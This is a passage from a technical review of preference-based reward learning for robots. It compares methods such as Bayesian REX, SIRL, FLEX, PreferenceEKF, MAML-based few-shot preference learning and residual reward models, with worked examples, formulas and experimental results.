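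### A posterior over the last layer

In most neural networks, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers that the layer below it produces. If the program freezes all the layers below, these numbers become fixed features, and the reward is again

R(s) = w · φ(s)

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this to get a posterior for tasks with image input. Its method, Bayesian REX, first trains the lower layers on recorded demonstrations with self-supervised prediction tasks, which need no human answers. It then freezes these layers and samples only w, using people's preferences between demonstrations and the Bradley-Terry formula.

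Freezing the lower layers makes sampling fast, as it is with hand-written features. The program runs each demonstration through the network once and adds up the features over time. It can then test a candidate w with one dot product per demonstration, which takes 768 multiplications for 12 demonstrations and 64 features. The log-likelihood is also concave in w again, so it no longer has the many equivalent peaks of a full network. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations had to work out the best behaviour for every candidate reward, which can take hours or days in a task with images.

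Brown and colleagues tested the method on Atari games, where it matched or outperformed leading methods that produce only a single estimate of the reward. The samples can also be used to set a lower bound on how well a policy is likely to do, and the researchers present evidence that such bounds can help detect a policy that exploits errors in the reward.

Users of Bayesian REX provide demonstrations and preferences between them, and the method does not select questions. In principle, a program could choose questions by applying information gain to the last layer, as it does to hand-written features. The number of features would still matter, because by the earlier estimate, learning the ratios of 64 weights takes at least 209 perfect answers.

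The posterior also leaves out uncertainty about the frozen layers. Suppose no cat appeared in the demonstrations and those layers don't respond to cats. Two trajectories that differ only in their distance to a cat then have identical features, so an active method would never choose them for a query, and having a person compare them anyway wouldn't change the posterior.

A less obvious error occurs when the laptop and the person were always next to each other in the demonstrations, because one feature may then respond to both. After enough answers, the posterior over that feature's weight will be narrow, but the program still can't determine whether the user wants the robot to avoid laptops or people. The posterior only measures uncertainty about how to combine the features, assuming they are the right ones. Linear methods make the same assumption about an engineer's list of features, but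 people can read that list to see what is missing, which they can't do with learned features.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the same arrangement for language models. It trains several small reward networks on the output of a frozen pre-trained language model and measures uncertainty by the spread of their predictions. This spread likewise does not account for any error in the frozen model.

### Asking people what looks alike

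Features from self-supervised training reflect whatever helps with prediction, which may have little to do with what people care about. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead learns features from people's judgments of similarity. The robot shows three trajectories, and the person picks the two most similar. A person might pick two carrying motions that stay close to the table and far from the laptop, even if the arm moves quite differently in each.

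A neural network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. The distance d between two trajectories is the squared distance between their lists. If the person picks P₁ and P₂ as the similar pair and leaves out N, training minimises

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

The loss is zero when N is further from each member of the pair than the two members are from each other, by at least the margin α. Otherwise, training pulls the pair together and pushes N away.

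Each of these questions has three possible answers, so it can give up to 1.58 bits of information, compared with one bit for a preference query. The answers concern the features rather than the reward, so people with opposite preferences can contribute to the same features. Someone who wants the cup near the laptop and someone who wants it far away should still agree on which ways of carrying it are alike.

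In one of the simulations, a trajectory of the robot arm consists of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated person's preferences depend on only four features: height above the table, how upright the cup is, distance to the laptop and distance to the person. In the simulations, features learned from similarity questions matched the true ones better, and led to rewards that generalised better, than features learned through self-supervised training or from preferences for other tasks. The benefit was also significant, but much smaller, in a user study with crowdsourced answers. Bobu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit partly to the difficulty of judging robot trajectories on a screen. Some participants also struggled to weigh the features against each other, which suggests that their preferences affected their judgements of similarity.

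SIRL computes the reward from its learned features with another small network instead of a weighted sum, so the reward is not linear and the features are not predefined. A weighted sum would be enough if the learned distances exactly matched those in the person's own feature space, because the learned features would then be a rotated or shifted copy of the person's. Similarity answers only show which distances are larger, so they don't guarantee an exact match.

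When the features have names, the robot can ask about them directly. Merker and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Peng, Sun, Shu and Abel that also asks people which features make a trajectory preferable. Suppose the person who picked trajectory A in the first coffee example adds that distance was the reason. This rules out the candidate that gives distance no weight, and the probabilities of the other three rise from 0.37, 0.31 and 0.21 to 0.42, 0.35 and 0.24. The extra answer takes the person a few seconds, but it only works for features already on the list.

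### Rewards as decision trees

Tom Bewley and Freddy Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, represent the reward as a decision tree. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and assigns a fixed reward to each final branch, or leaf. For the robot that should slow down near people, a small tree would be enough:

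| Is somebody near? | Is the robot moving fast? | Reward per time step |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | −1 |
| Yes | No | 0 |

With a weighted sum, the engineer would have to think of adding a product term to capture the interaction, whereas a program that grows a tree can find it from the answers. Bewley and Lecue's method is active and trains the robot as it learns the reward. They tested it with simulated and human feedback, and used the tree's readable rules to look for mistakes in the learned reward.

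Once the questions in the tree are fixed, the reward of a trajectory is again a weighted sum. The features are the number of time steps spent in each leaf, and the weights are the leaves' rewards. Finding the questions is harder, because there are far too many possible trees to check and a slight change in a threshold can change a prediction abruptly.

Trees are also poor at representing gradual preferences. A tree with thresholds at 4 and 6 metres per second can favour speeds between them, but it treats 4.1 and 5 as equally good. Adding thresholds makes the steps finer, but each new leaf adds another number to learn. The engineer must still provide the quantities the tree tests, so a tree can't account for a cat unless something measures the distance to it.

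### Features from a language model

From a comparison, the robot can learn which trajectory is better, but not which feature its reward is missing. A person can name that feature in a spoken or typed correction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to turn corrections into changes to a linear reward's list of features.

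If somebody tells the robot not to spill coffee on the laptop, FLEX can add, broaden and remove features. It first prompts the language model to check whether the current features already cover the complaint. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. FLEX then prompts the model for the intention behind the correction and broadens features where this makes sense, for example from distance to the laptop to distance to any electronic device. Finally, it uses the model to check each feature and removes the irrelevant ones, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

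The weights come from demonstrations rather than comparisons, but the result is an ordinary list of features that an active method could also use. Merker and colleagues, for example, allow candidate features to come from a language model.

The first tests used a small grid world with simulated demonstrations. The table shows the average reward for three of the seven scenarios, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best.

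| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | All three problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features from a full list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Language model rewrites the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Adding a feature is enough when the only problem is that one is missing. But a list that only grows fills up with narrow features. In longer sequences of corrections with a simulated arm, every method except FLEX got worse as corrections accumulated. Asking the language model to do everything at once gave erratic results.

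Twelve people then typed corrections for simulated tasks such as carrying coffee or a lit candle. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance, understanding of their intentions and avoidance of unintended consequences. Compared with the remove-only method, only the difference in understanding was significant. Participants corrected the robot towards assigned goals that most people would share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

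FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, so it breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may write better code or make fewer mistakes about relevance. But even a better model can't know that a particular person likes the coffee close to the laptop because the rest of the table has to stay clear. FLEX also ignores the strength of a correction. If somebody says to stay even further from the laptop, it checks that the laptop is on the feature list but doesn't change the weight. The person therefore still has to describe the missing feature in corrections and provide demonstrations or comparisons to set the weights.

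A language model can also narrow the inputs of a neural reward. *Masked IRL* (2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction and uses a language model to identify which parts of the robot's state matter for it. One version sets all the other inputs to zero before they reach the reward network, and another uses the same information in the training loss. Just giving the network the instruction as an extra input wasn't enough, because the network easily learned accidental patterns in the demonstrations. This approach doesn't require a handwritten formula for distance to the laptop, but the laptop's position must be among the inputs, and the instruction has to make clear that it matters.

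## Choosing questions for a neural reward

To choose questions by information gain, a program has to calculate how much uncertainty remains about the reward. This is easy for a weighted sum and much harder for a neural network. Hejna and Sadigh argue that designers of active methods restrict the reward to a simple class so that they can find the most informative questions. They add that even these methods aren't significantly more data-efficient than random sampling in practice. If both points are right, an engineer who switches to a neural reward can no longer find the most informative questions but loses little data efficiency.

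Later work has weakened the first point. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a method called PreferenceEKF to calculate information gain for small neural rewards. It is less clear how much well-chosen questions help a neural reward, and most of the evidence comes from simulated teachers.

### Why one network isn't enough

Information gain compares how unpredictable an answer is to the program with how unpredictable it would be to someone who knew the true reward. To estimate it, the program draws M possible rewards from the posterior and computes

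information gain ≈ H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

where pₘ is the probability of answer A under reward m, p̄ is the average of these probabilities, and H is the entropy in bits. With only one reward, M is 1, the two terms are equal, and every question scores zero. A single trained network therefore gives the program no way to rank questions by information gain, however accurate the network is. PEBBLE's default rule, which picks pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5, uses only H(p̄). It can't distinguish a question that the network hasn't learned to answer from one that anybody would find a toss-up.

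For a linear reward, each sample is a short list of weights. For a small network with 5,600 parameters, even a Gaussian posterior needs a covariance matrix with 31 million entries, and PEBBLE's larger networks would need about 20 billion. Sampling by a random walk through the parameters is also slow, because each step requires rerunning the network on every segment the person has judged. Scoring questions takes more computation too. One question about two 50-step segments requires 10,000 network evaluations under 100 sampled networks, compared with 100 dot products under 100 linear rewards.

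Most researchers use an ensemble instead. They train several networks on the same answers, each from a different random starting point. The networks' reward estimates should be similar where the answers determine the reward and differ elsewhere. Ensembles of three or five are common, and each added network requires more computation.

Dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. During training, the program randomly switches off a share of the network's connections, 30% in Zhou and Biyik's tests. It does the same when predicting, so each random pattern acts as a slightly different network.

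Neither method guarantees that the networks differ by the right amount. Five networks trained in the same way may all make the same prediction about a situation that no question covered, and the program will then treat that prediction as certain. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier studies that found dropout approximates the posterior poorly.

### Disagreement over winners and over probabilities

A popular rule is to ask the question the networks disagree on most, but researchers measure disagreement in different ways. Zhou and Biyik describe it as the variance in the predicted winner, where each network predicts either A or B. Hejna and Sadigh use the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities, and Metcalf and colleagues use the variance in the networks' predictions.

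Suppose half the networks give A a probability of 0.51 and the other half give it 0.49. The votes are evenly split, so the variance in the predicted winner is at its maximum. But every network's prediction is close to a coin toss, so the answer would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information. A thousand such answers would provide at most 0.3 bits. The table compares this question with two others.

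| Predictions of the two halves | Variance in predicted winner | Standard deviation of probabilities | Entropy of the average (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

A program that counts votes would score the top two questions equally and would never ask the bottom one, because all the networks vote for A. Entropy also gives the top two the same score. The standard deviation of the probabilities ranks all three questions in the same order as information gain, so it is a much better substitute and just as easy to compute.

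In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, information gain was the best rule overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. PreferenceEKF learned no better from questions chosen by disagreement or entropy than from random ones. If their program counts votes as they describe, this result is weak evidence of how well Hejna and Sadigh's version of disagreement works.

### How PreferenceEKF works

PreferenceEKF samples from a posterior over a small part of the parameter space. The program first trains the reward network on eight answered questions, using 420 steps of ordinary gradient descent. It ignores the first 20 steps and saves the parameters at every other step after that, which gives 200 snapshots. It then applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in which a set of points varies. From then on, the network's parameters θ can only take the form

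θ = θ* + Az

where θ* is the last snapshot, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers that says how far to move along each of them. This restriction makes sense if networks have many more parameters than a task requires, and Zhou and Biyik cite several studies that support this. The covariance matrix for z has 40,000 entries instead of 31 million.

After each answer, the program updates its estimate of z with an extended Kalman filter. Engineers use Kalman filters to track things like a vehicle's position from noisy sensor readings, and here the answers serve as the readings. The filter needs the prediction to be linear in z, so the program replaces the curved Bradley-Terry formula with its tangent at the current estimate.

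With a single number z instead of 200, the update is

K = sH / (sH² + V)

new estimate = z + K(y − p)

new variance = s(1 − KH)

where s is the current variance of z, p is the predicted probability of answer A, H is the slope of p with respect to z, and V is the amount of noise expected in the answers. The value of y is 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B.

Zhou and Biyik set both the starting variance and V to 0.07. Suppose the reward difference between A and B is 4z and the current estimate of z is 0. Then p is 0.5, H is 1 and K is 0.5. If the person picks A, the estimate moves to 0.25 and the variance halves to 0.035. The program now gives A a probability of 0.73.

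The slope is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when the network is confident, so a confident network learns slowly from its mistakes. If the estimate in the example were −1, the network would give A a probability of only 0.02. Picking A would then move the estimate by just 0.07, compared with 0.25 before, even though the answer was unlikely. Zhou and Biyik recompute the tangent five times per answer, which raises the change to about 0.10. Ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss instead makes larger corrections after surprising answers.

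To pick the next question, the program draws 100 values of z, turns each into a full network, and looks for the pair with the highest information gain in a pool of 150,000. It never has to retrain on earlier answers, because the posterior already reflects them.

### Sixty answers in simulation

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated walking robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and agents in mazes. After the eight warm-up answers, each program received 60 more from a simulated teacher that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so 5% to 15% of its answers favoured the worse segment. They measured how much probability each learned reward gave to the teacher's answers on 3,000 test questions, and averaged this over the whole learning curve so that faster learning scored higher.

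The experiments compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation of the whole network's posterior, and a random walk over only the last layer, similar to Bayesian REX. Each method learned once from questions chosen by information gain and once from random questions.

| Method | Gain from choosing questions | p-value | PreferenceEKF's lead with chosen questions |
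|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Random walk over last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

The ensemble's gain is good evidence that active selection can work with complex rewards too. But PreferenceEKF gained very little, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that it did no better with chosen questions than with random ones. By their figures, PreferenceEKF with random questions would still beat the ensemble with chosen ones by about 0.04, so most of its advantage comes from how it learns from an answer. It was often ahead right after the warm-up, before the program had chosen any questions, possibly because the other methods had overfitted to the first eight answers.

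PreferenceEKF also trained much faster. With chosen questions, it took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for the random walk, and it was roughly five times as fast as the ensemble. When Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods to the same amount of computation per answer, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn.

PreferenceEKF still did best when every method used only five sampled networks, so its larger number of samples doesn't explain its success. It also did best without any warm-up answers, when it used random directions instead of those from the training path. Random directions worked worse when there were few of them, but caught up as the number grew. However, the method is sensitive to its noise settings. With too much starting variance and too little expected noise, it overfit after a few answers. With too little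 starting variance and too much expected noise, it barely learned. An engineer with only 60 answers from a real person would have little data for tuning these settings.

The choice of method clearly affected prediction, but better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik used each learned reward to train a policy on the recorded data, and all the active methods produced policies of similar quality, equal to or slightly worse than a policy trained on the true reward. Part of the reason may be that this kind of training sometimes depends little on the reward, because a policy can do well by imitating the recordings if they come from an expert. Zhou and Biyik checked for this by training policies with every reward set to zero, and these did worse than the true-reward policies on most tasks.

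### Images and real robot data

The filter gets much slower as its inputs grow, and ten small colour images contain 211,680 numbers. So for three image-based tasks from V-D4RL, Zhou and Biyik used a pretrained image network to reduce each image to 512 numbers, which they averaged over the segment. They fine-tuned the whole reward model on 150 answers, then froze the image network and tracked only the final layers' parameters, in 500 dimensions. PreferenceEKF did about as well as the ensemble and better than dropout. The benefit of choosing questions varied between tasks, although PreferenceEKF showed some improvement overall.

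Zhou and Biyik call this promising, but it is a weaker test of learning from few answers because the warm-up alone used more than twice as many answers as an entire run on D4RL. The posterior leaves out uncertainty about the frozen image network, as it does in Bayesian REX. Averaging over the segment discards the order of events, so the final layers receive the same input whether the robot picks something up or puts it down by reversing the same movement.

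Another experiment used recordings of five real robot arms doing three manipulation tasks. PreferenceEKF and the random walk over the last layer did best. The program paired each successful trajectory with a failed one and labelled the success as preferred, so no person compared trajectories. The reward network received only the gripper's position and rotation and whether it was open. It did not receive the objects' positions, so it probably learned which arm movements usually go with success.

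### Chosen questions against random ones

Hejna and Sadigh cite two studies to support their claim about random sampling, neither about robot rewards. *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) is about visual question answering, in which a program answers questions about pictures, and *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) is about active learning more generally. The claim is too broad for small reward models, since the Gaussian process in the mini-golf study did significantly better with chosen questions than with random ones.

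Selection rules have had more varied results with neural rewards. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based deep reinforcement learning, compared several rules by training PEBBLE on a simulated four-legged robot. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement or by entropy led to better walking than choosing them at random. Another rule, which picks pairs that cover the recorded behaviour as evenly as possible, was no better than random and took longer to run.

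With a budget of 2,000 questions and a teacher who could call two segments equally good, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules, and so fewer clear preferences, but still led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain questions are informative enough to make up for the ties. Metcalf and colleagues chose disagreement for their experiments because it had most reliably led to the best policies in that comparison.

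Hejna and Sadigh also select questions by disagreement in their own method, which starts from a reward network pretrained on other tasks. When they chose questions at random instead, performance fell on some Meta-World tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and stayed the same on others.

*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several simulated teachers with conflicting preferences, compared random questions with the most uncertain ones from a pool ten times as large. Choosing by uncertainty helped only modestly. Segment length mattered considerably more, because a longer segment covers more behaviour. But a simulated teacher can judge a long segment as quickly as a short one, while a person has to watch it. The comparison would therefore be fairer if it fixed the minutes of viewing rather than the number of questions.

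Research on language models shows that a poorly chosen rule for selecting questions can do worse than random selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, two established methods succeeded at finding the best responses, but the pairs they chose were less useful for training than random pairs. They tended to compare one good response with another, so the pairs differed too little in quality. Two rules designed to pick pairs with a large difference in quality did better than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) adds that simple baselines can be competitive when a strong pretrained model already produces good candidates.

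Active selection can help a neural reward, but the gain depends on the task, the selection rule and how the program measures uncertainty. The gain is also small compared with those from some other changes, such as SENIOR's combination of clearer questions and guided exploration.

### Questions that look identical

When Hejna and Sadigh asked people the questions that their networks disagreed about, the two segments often looked identical. A reward network receives exact joint positions, so it can give different scores to movements that differ by a few millimetres, but a person watching two short videos can't see the difference.

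For linear rewards, information gain was meant to avoid questions that the person would find hard by penalising them. With a neural reward, the penalty works only if the networks predict that the person would have almost no preference between the two segments. Networks trained on a handful of answers can be confident and wrong. If half of them confidently predict one answer and half predict the other, the question scores highly even if nobody could tell the segments apart.

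Hejna and Sadigh let people skip a question, asked more random questions, and trained the robot for longer between rounds of questions. Skipped questions still counted towards the budget. Their pretrained reward also helped on the Meta-World tasks, because it led the robot to interact with objects early on, which made its segments easier to tell apart than PEBBLE's.

Most of these tests involved a single expert who knew the benchmarks. Answering all the questions for a task took between 22 minutes and an hour, including the robot's training time. On one simple task, in which an arm with two joints reaches for a hidden goal, four people familiar with robot learning each gave 48 answers per policy. The results got worse only when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

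Choosing questions actively can lose its benefit if the chosen questions are hard to answer. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, an answer that is right 90% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and one that is right 75% of the time provides at most 0.19. An active rule that lowers a person's accuracy from 90% to 75% would have to choose questions that are otherwise almost three times as informative to make up for the extra mistakes.

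### Simulated teachers and people

Researchers who use simulated teachers usually miss this cost. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) observe that most preference research in robotics uses a known reward function instead of real people, who are expensive. They add that these simulated teachers give the same answer every time, and that this lack of noise can make true preferences harder to learn.

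The reason is that the frequency of mistakes indicates how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the better segment 55% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. A perfect teacher always picks the better segment, so its answers show which segment is better but not by how much.

Perfect teachers can also make a bad selection rule look good. Counting the networks' votes is a sensible rule for a perfect teacher but a very poor one for people. In the earlier example, half the networks give A a probability of 0.51 and half give it 0.49. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model would answer almost at random, so the answer would provide only 0.0003 bits of information. A perfect teacher would always pick the segment with the higher reward, however small the difference, so the answer would reveal which half of the networks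 was right and provide a full bit.

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref to make simulated teachers more realistic. It includes six:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the question if both segments have a low reward |
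| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the segment |

They ran PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with the Stochastic and Mistake teachers. On the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. This supports letting people avoid forced choices, as Hejna and Sadigh did and the "About Equal" button does for linear rewards.

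These teachers still differ from people in ways that matter for active selection. The Mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time on every question, whether the two segments are nearly identical or one shows the robot falling over, so a program doesn't get more wrong answers by asking hard questions. The Stochastic teacher is more realistic because it makes more mistakes when the rewards are close. But its error rate depends only on total reward, which may not match what a person sees. Two segments with the same reward can look completely different, and the rewards can also differ because of something the video doesn't show, even when the segments look the same.

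Zhou and Biyik also ran all five methods on real people's answers that an earlier project had crowdsourced. None of the methods predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent. That is plausible, but the annotators may also have made more mistakes than the simulated teacher, or judged the clips by something other than the sum of the rewards. Having each person answer both chosen and random questions, as in the mini-golf study, would help separate these explanations.

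## Using data from other tasks to reduce the questions

Choosing questions well only modestly reduces the number of answers needed to train a neural reward. Hejna and Sadigh therefore train the reward network first on data from earlier tasks, and use the person's answers only to adjust it. For example, data from learning to open windows and drawers should help a robot learn what a person wants done with a door.

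Any method that learns from few answers needs a prior, an assumption about which rewards are likely before the person has answered anything. In a linear method, the prior comes from the engineer's list of features, which rules out almost every possible reward. Hejna and Sadigh want to get the prior from data instead, without fixing the form of the reward.

### Weights that adapt quickly

Their method, few-shot preference learning, uses an algorithm called MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning). MAML looks for starting weights that become good at a task after a little training, even if they aren't good at any task beforehand. The starting weights ψ minimise

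Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is a set of answered questions about earlier task i, L is the cross-entropy loss, and α is the size of a training step. The term ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ) is the network after one training step on task i, so the sum measures how well the network does on each task after that step.

MAML can give a very different result from ordinary training on all the tasks together. Suppose a reward has a single weight w. On one earlier task the loss is 2w², so the ideal weight is 0. On another it is 0.5(w − 1)², so the ideal weight is 1. Ordinary training would settle at 0.2, nearer the first task's ideal because that loss is steeper. With a step size of α = 0.2, MAML would start at 0.8. One step on the first task then takes w from 0.8 to 0.16, so starting far from that task's ideal does little harm. A step on the second task makes less progress, so it helps more to start near that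 task's ideal. After one step on each task, the two losses add up to about 0.06 from MAML's starting point and 0.21 from the ordinary one.

When the robot begins a new task, the program asks a few questions, adjusts the network to fit the answers, and trains the policy on the adjusted reward. After each further round of questions, it resets the network to its pre-trained weights and adapts it to all the answers so far. Hejna and Sadigh also tried continuing from the latest weights instead. In the manipulation tasks, that version generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the version with resets.

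In practice, the program adapts the network for up to 40 steps, stopping when the network predicts 95% of the answers correctly. If the network doesn't reach 95% by then, the program switches to ordinary training.

### Ten earlier tasks and six new ones

For the main experiment, Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained the network on 10 simulated tasks from Meta-World. Each task had 25 variations with different object positions, giving 250 reward functions. For each one, they recorded the benchmark's scripted policies with added noise, along with some random movement, and generated 6,000 questions. They used the benchmark's hand-written rewards to answer all 1.5 million questions.

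They then tested the method on six tasks that were not among the 10, with a simulated teacher and a twentieth of PEBBLE's maximum number of answers. The budgets were 200 answers for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. The robot succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. On every task except pressing the button, it eventually did as well as a robot trained on the true reward. Halving the budgets made almost no difference for closing the window, unlocking the door and sweeping.

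Christiano and colleagues measured 3 to 5 seconds per answer. At that rate, 200 answers take 10 to 17 minutes, and 2,500 take two to three and a half hours. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that the most complex tasks still need more answers than they would like.

The table compares the answers used in pre-training with those used for each new task.

| New task | Earlier rewards | Pre-training answers | New answers |
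|---|---|---|---|
| Six Meta-World tasks | 250 | 1,500,000 | 200–2,500, simulated |
| Running at a set speed | 10 | 400,000 | about 100, simulated |
| Moving a point to a hidden goal | 16 | 64,000 | 36, from a person |
| Reaching a hidden goal with a two-joint arm | 12 | 48,000 | 48, from a person |
| Closing a window | 250 | 1,500,000 | 64, from a person |
| Closing a door | 250 | 1,500,000 | 100, from a person |

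In the running task, PEBBLE did not come close to the same result even with 1,000 answers. But Hejna and Sadigh left out PEBBLE's exploration phase, which they say helps with locomotion. The new speed, 1.5 metres per second, was also in the middle of the pre-training range of 0.25 to 2.75.

The main experiment gives strong evidence that data from related tasks can replace many answers. It is less informative about MAML itself, because the main comparison didn't include a network pre-trained in the ordinary way on the same 1.5 million answers.

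### A person and a real arm

With 64 answers from a person, the method learned to close a window, unlike PEBBLE, although each method had only two runs per task.

The door-closing task showed a weakness of pre-training. The robot could close the door by slamming its arm into it, but the pre-trained reward encouraged it to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh call this over-regularisation, meaning that pre-training kept the reward too close to what had worked in earlier tasks. They also expect that training a reward from scratch would work better than adapting the pre-trained one if the new task were very different from the earlier ones, but they did not test how different it would have to be.

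They also transferred policies from simulation to a real Franka arm, which had to reach a hidden goal or push a block to one. Pre-training used several hundred thousand answers about other goals. The simulated teacher then gave 200 answers for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. The table shows the average final distance from the goal in metres.

| Task | Few-shot method | PEBBLE | Threshold for success |
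|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| Reaching, second goal | 0.056 | 0.129 | 0.025 |
| Pushing, first goal | 0.188 | 0.280 | 0.05 |
| Pushing, second goal | 0.056 | 0.173 | 0.05 |

The few-shot method came closer to the goal every time, but its average error was never within the threshold that Hejna and Sadigh set for success. On the first pushing goal, it missed by almost four times the width of the block. The second goal was easier for both methods, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table.

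These two tasks also don't need a neural reward. The true reward for reaching was the negative squared distance between the gripper at (x, y, z) and the goal at (g₁, g₂, g₃), which expands to

2g₁x + 2g₂y + 2g₃z − (x² + y² + z²) − (g₁² + g₂² + g₃²)

The last bracket is a constant, so it doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length. The rest is a weighted sum of four features: x, y, z and x² + y² + z². A linear reward with these features can represent every possible goal exactly, and the person's answers only have to determine three numbers. Locating a goal to within 2.5 centimetres along each axis of a cube one metre wide takes about 13 bits, or 13 perfect answers. The pushing reward is also a weighted sum of a few terms of this kind.

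An engineer would have to think of these features, and real answers would be noisier. Still, the critique's own real-robot experiment does not support its case against linear rewards. The Meta-World tasks are a better test of flexibility because their rewards contain products and thresholds.

### A rough reward in place of earlier tasks

Residual reward models don't need answers about earlier tasks. Cao and colleagues start from a rough reward for the new task and train a network to correct it. The rough reward can come from an engineer, a language model or demonstrations.

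For the language version, GPT-5 wrote five candidate rewards from the simulator's source code for the task, with the reward function removed. The candidate that performed best became the prior, without further changes. Learning with this prior was the fastest on the Meta-World tasks, but on locomotion it was slower than with a hand-written prior.

One of GPT-5's rewards shows the kind of mistake that people's answers then have to correct. For a two-legged walker, GPT-5 chose sensible quantities (speed, upright posture and height) but combined them in a weighted sum, which gives a robot standing still at the right height half the maximum reward. The benchmark's reward multiplies posture by a term for speed, so standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum.

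For the third version, Cao and colleagues extracted a reward from 50 demonstrations. They kept this reward fixed and added a learned correction, which reached 100% success on the button task. They also tried training a network on the demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on preferences, but success levelled off at 20%. They attribute this to the change of training objective, which can damage what the network has already learned. Hejna and Sadigh avoid such a change by using preference questions in both phases.

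The demonstration prior was the weakest when answers were scarce or unreliable. With 10% of the simulated answers wrong, the robot pressed the button in 47% of attempts, compared with over 90% for each of the other two priors. Demonstrations cover only some of the situations a robot can get into, so in the others the robot relies mostly on the correction.

The correction can fix even a badly wrong prior, but it is limited to between −1 and 1 at each time step. Cao and colleagues scale down any prior whose values vary much more than that, because otherwise no number of answers could reverse a large mistake.

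On the real Franka arm, the hand-written prior made a large difference to the final success rate only for picking up a block. The success rate was 100% against PEBBLE's 95% for reaching, and 95% against 90% for pushing. Someone still had to set up the robot to measure the quantities used in the prior, since the cameras needed a marker on the block to track its position. The approach doesn't depend on how similar the new task is to earlier ones, but each new task needs its own rough reward.

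### Feedback in words

People usually know why they prefer one trajectory to another, but a comparison doesn't record the reason. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show the person a single trajectory and ask for a suggestion, such as "move farther from the stove". With three features that can each go up or down, the person can give six different suggestions, so one answer can provide up to 2.6 bits, while a comparison provides at most one.

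The program first has to learn what such sentences mean for the robot's movements. Pre-training uses pairs of trajectories A and B, each with a sentence that describes how B differs from A. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns the sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Training minimises

−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is low when the sentence points in the same direction as the change from A to B. When a person later comments on a trajectory φ, the program treats φ + ψ as an improved trajectory that the person prefers to the original. It also infers that the person would prefer this improvement to those that other sentences would have produced, since the person could have chosen any of them.

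The reward is a neural network that takes φ as its input. With a linear reward, the difference in reward between φ + ψ and φ would be w · ψ, whichever trajectory the person had watched. Somebody who says "faster" after a slow movement and "slower" after a fast one would seem to contradict themselves. A neural network can represent a preferred speed in between.

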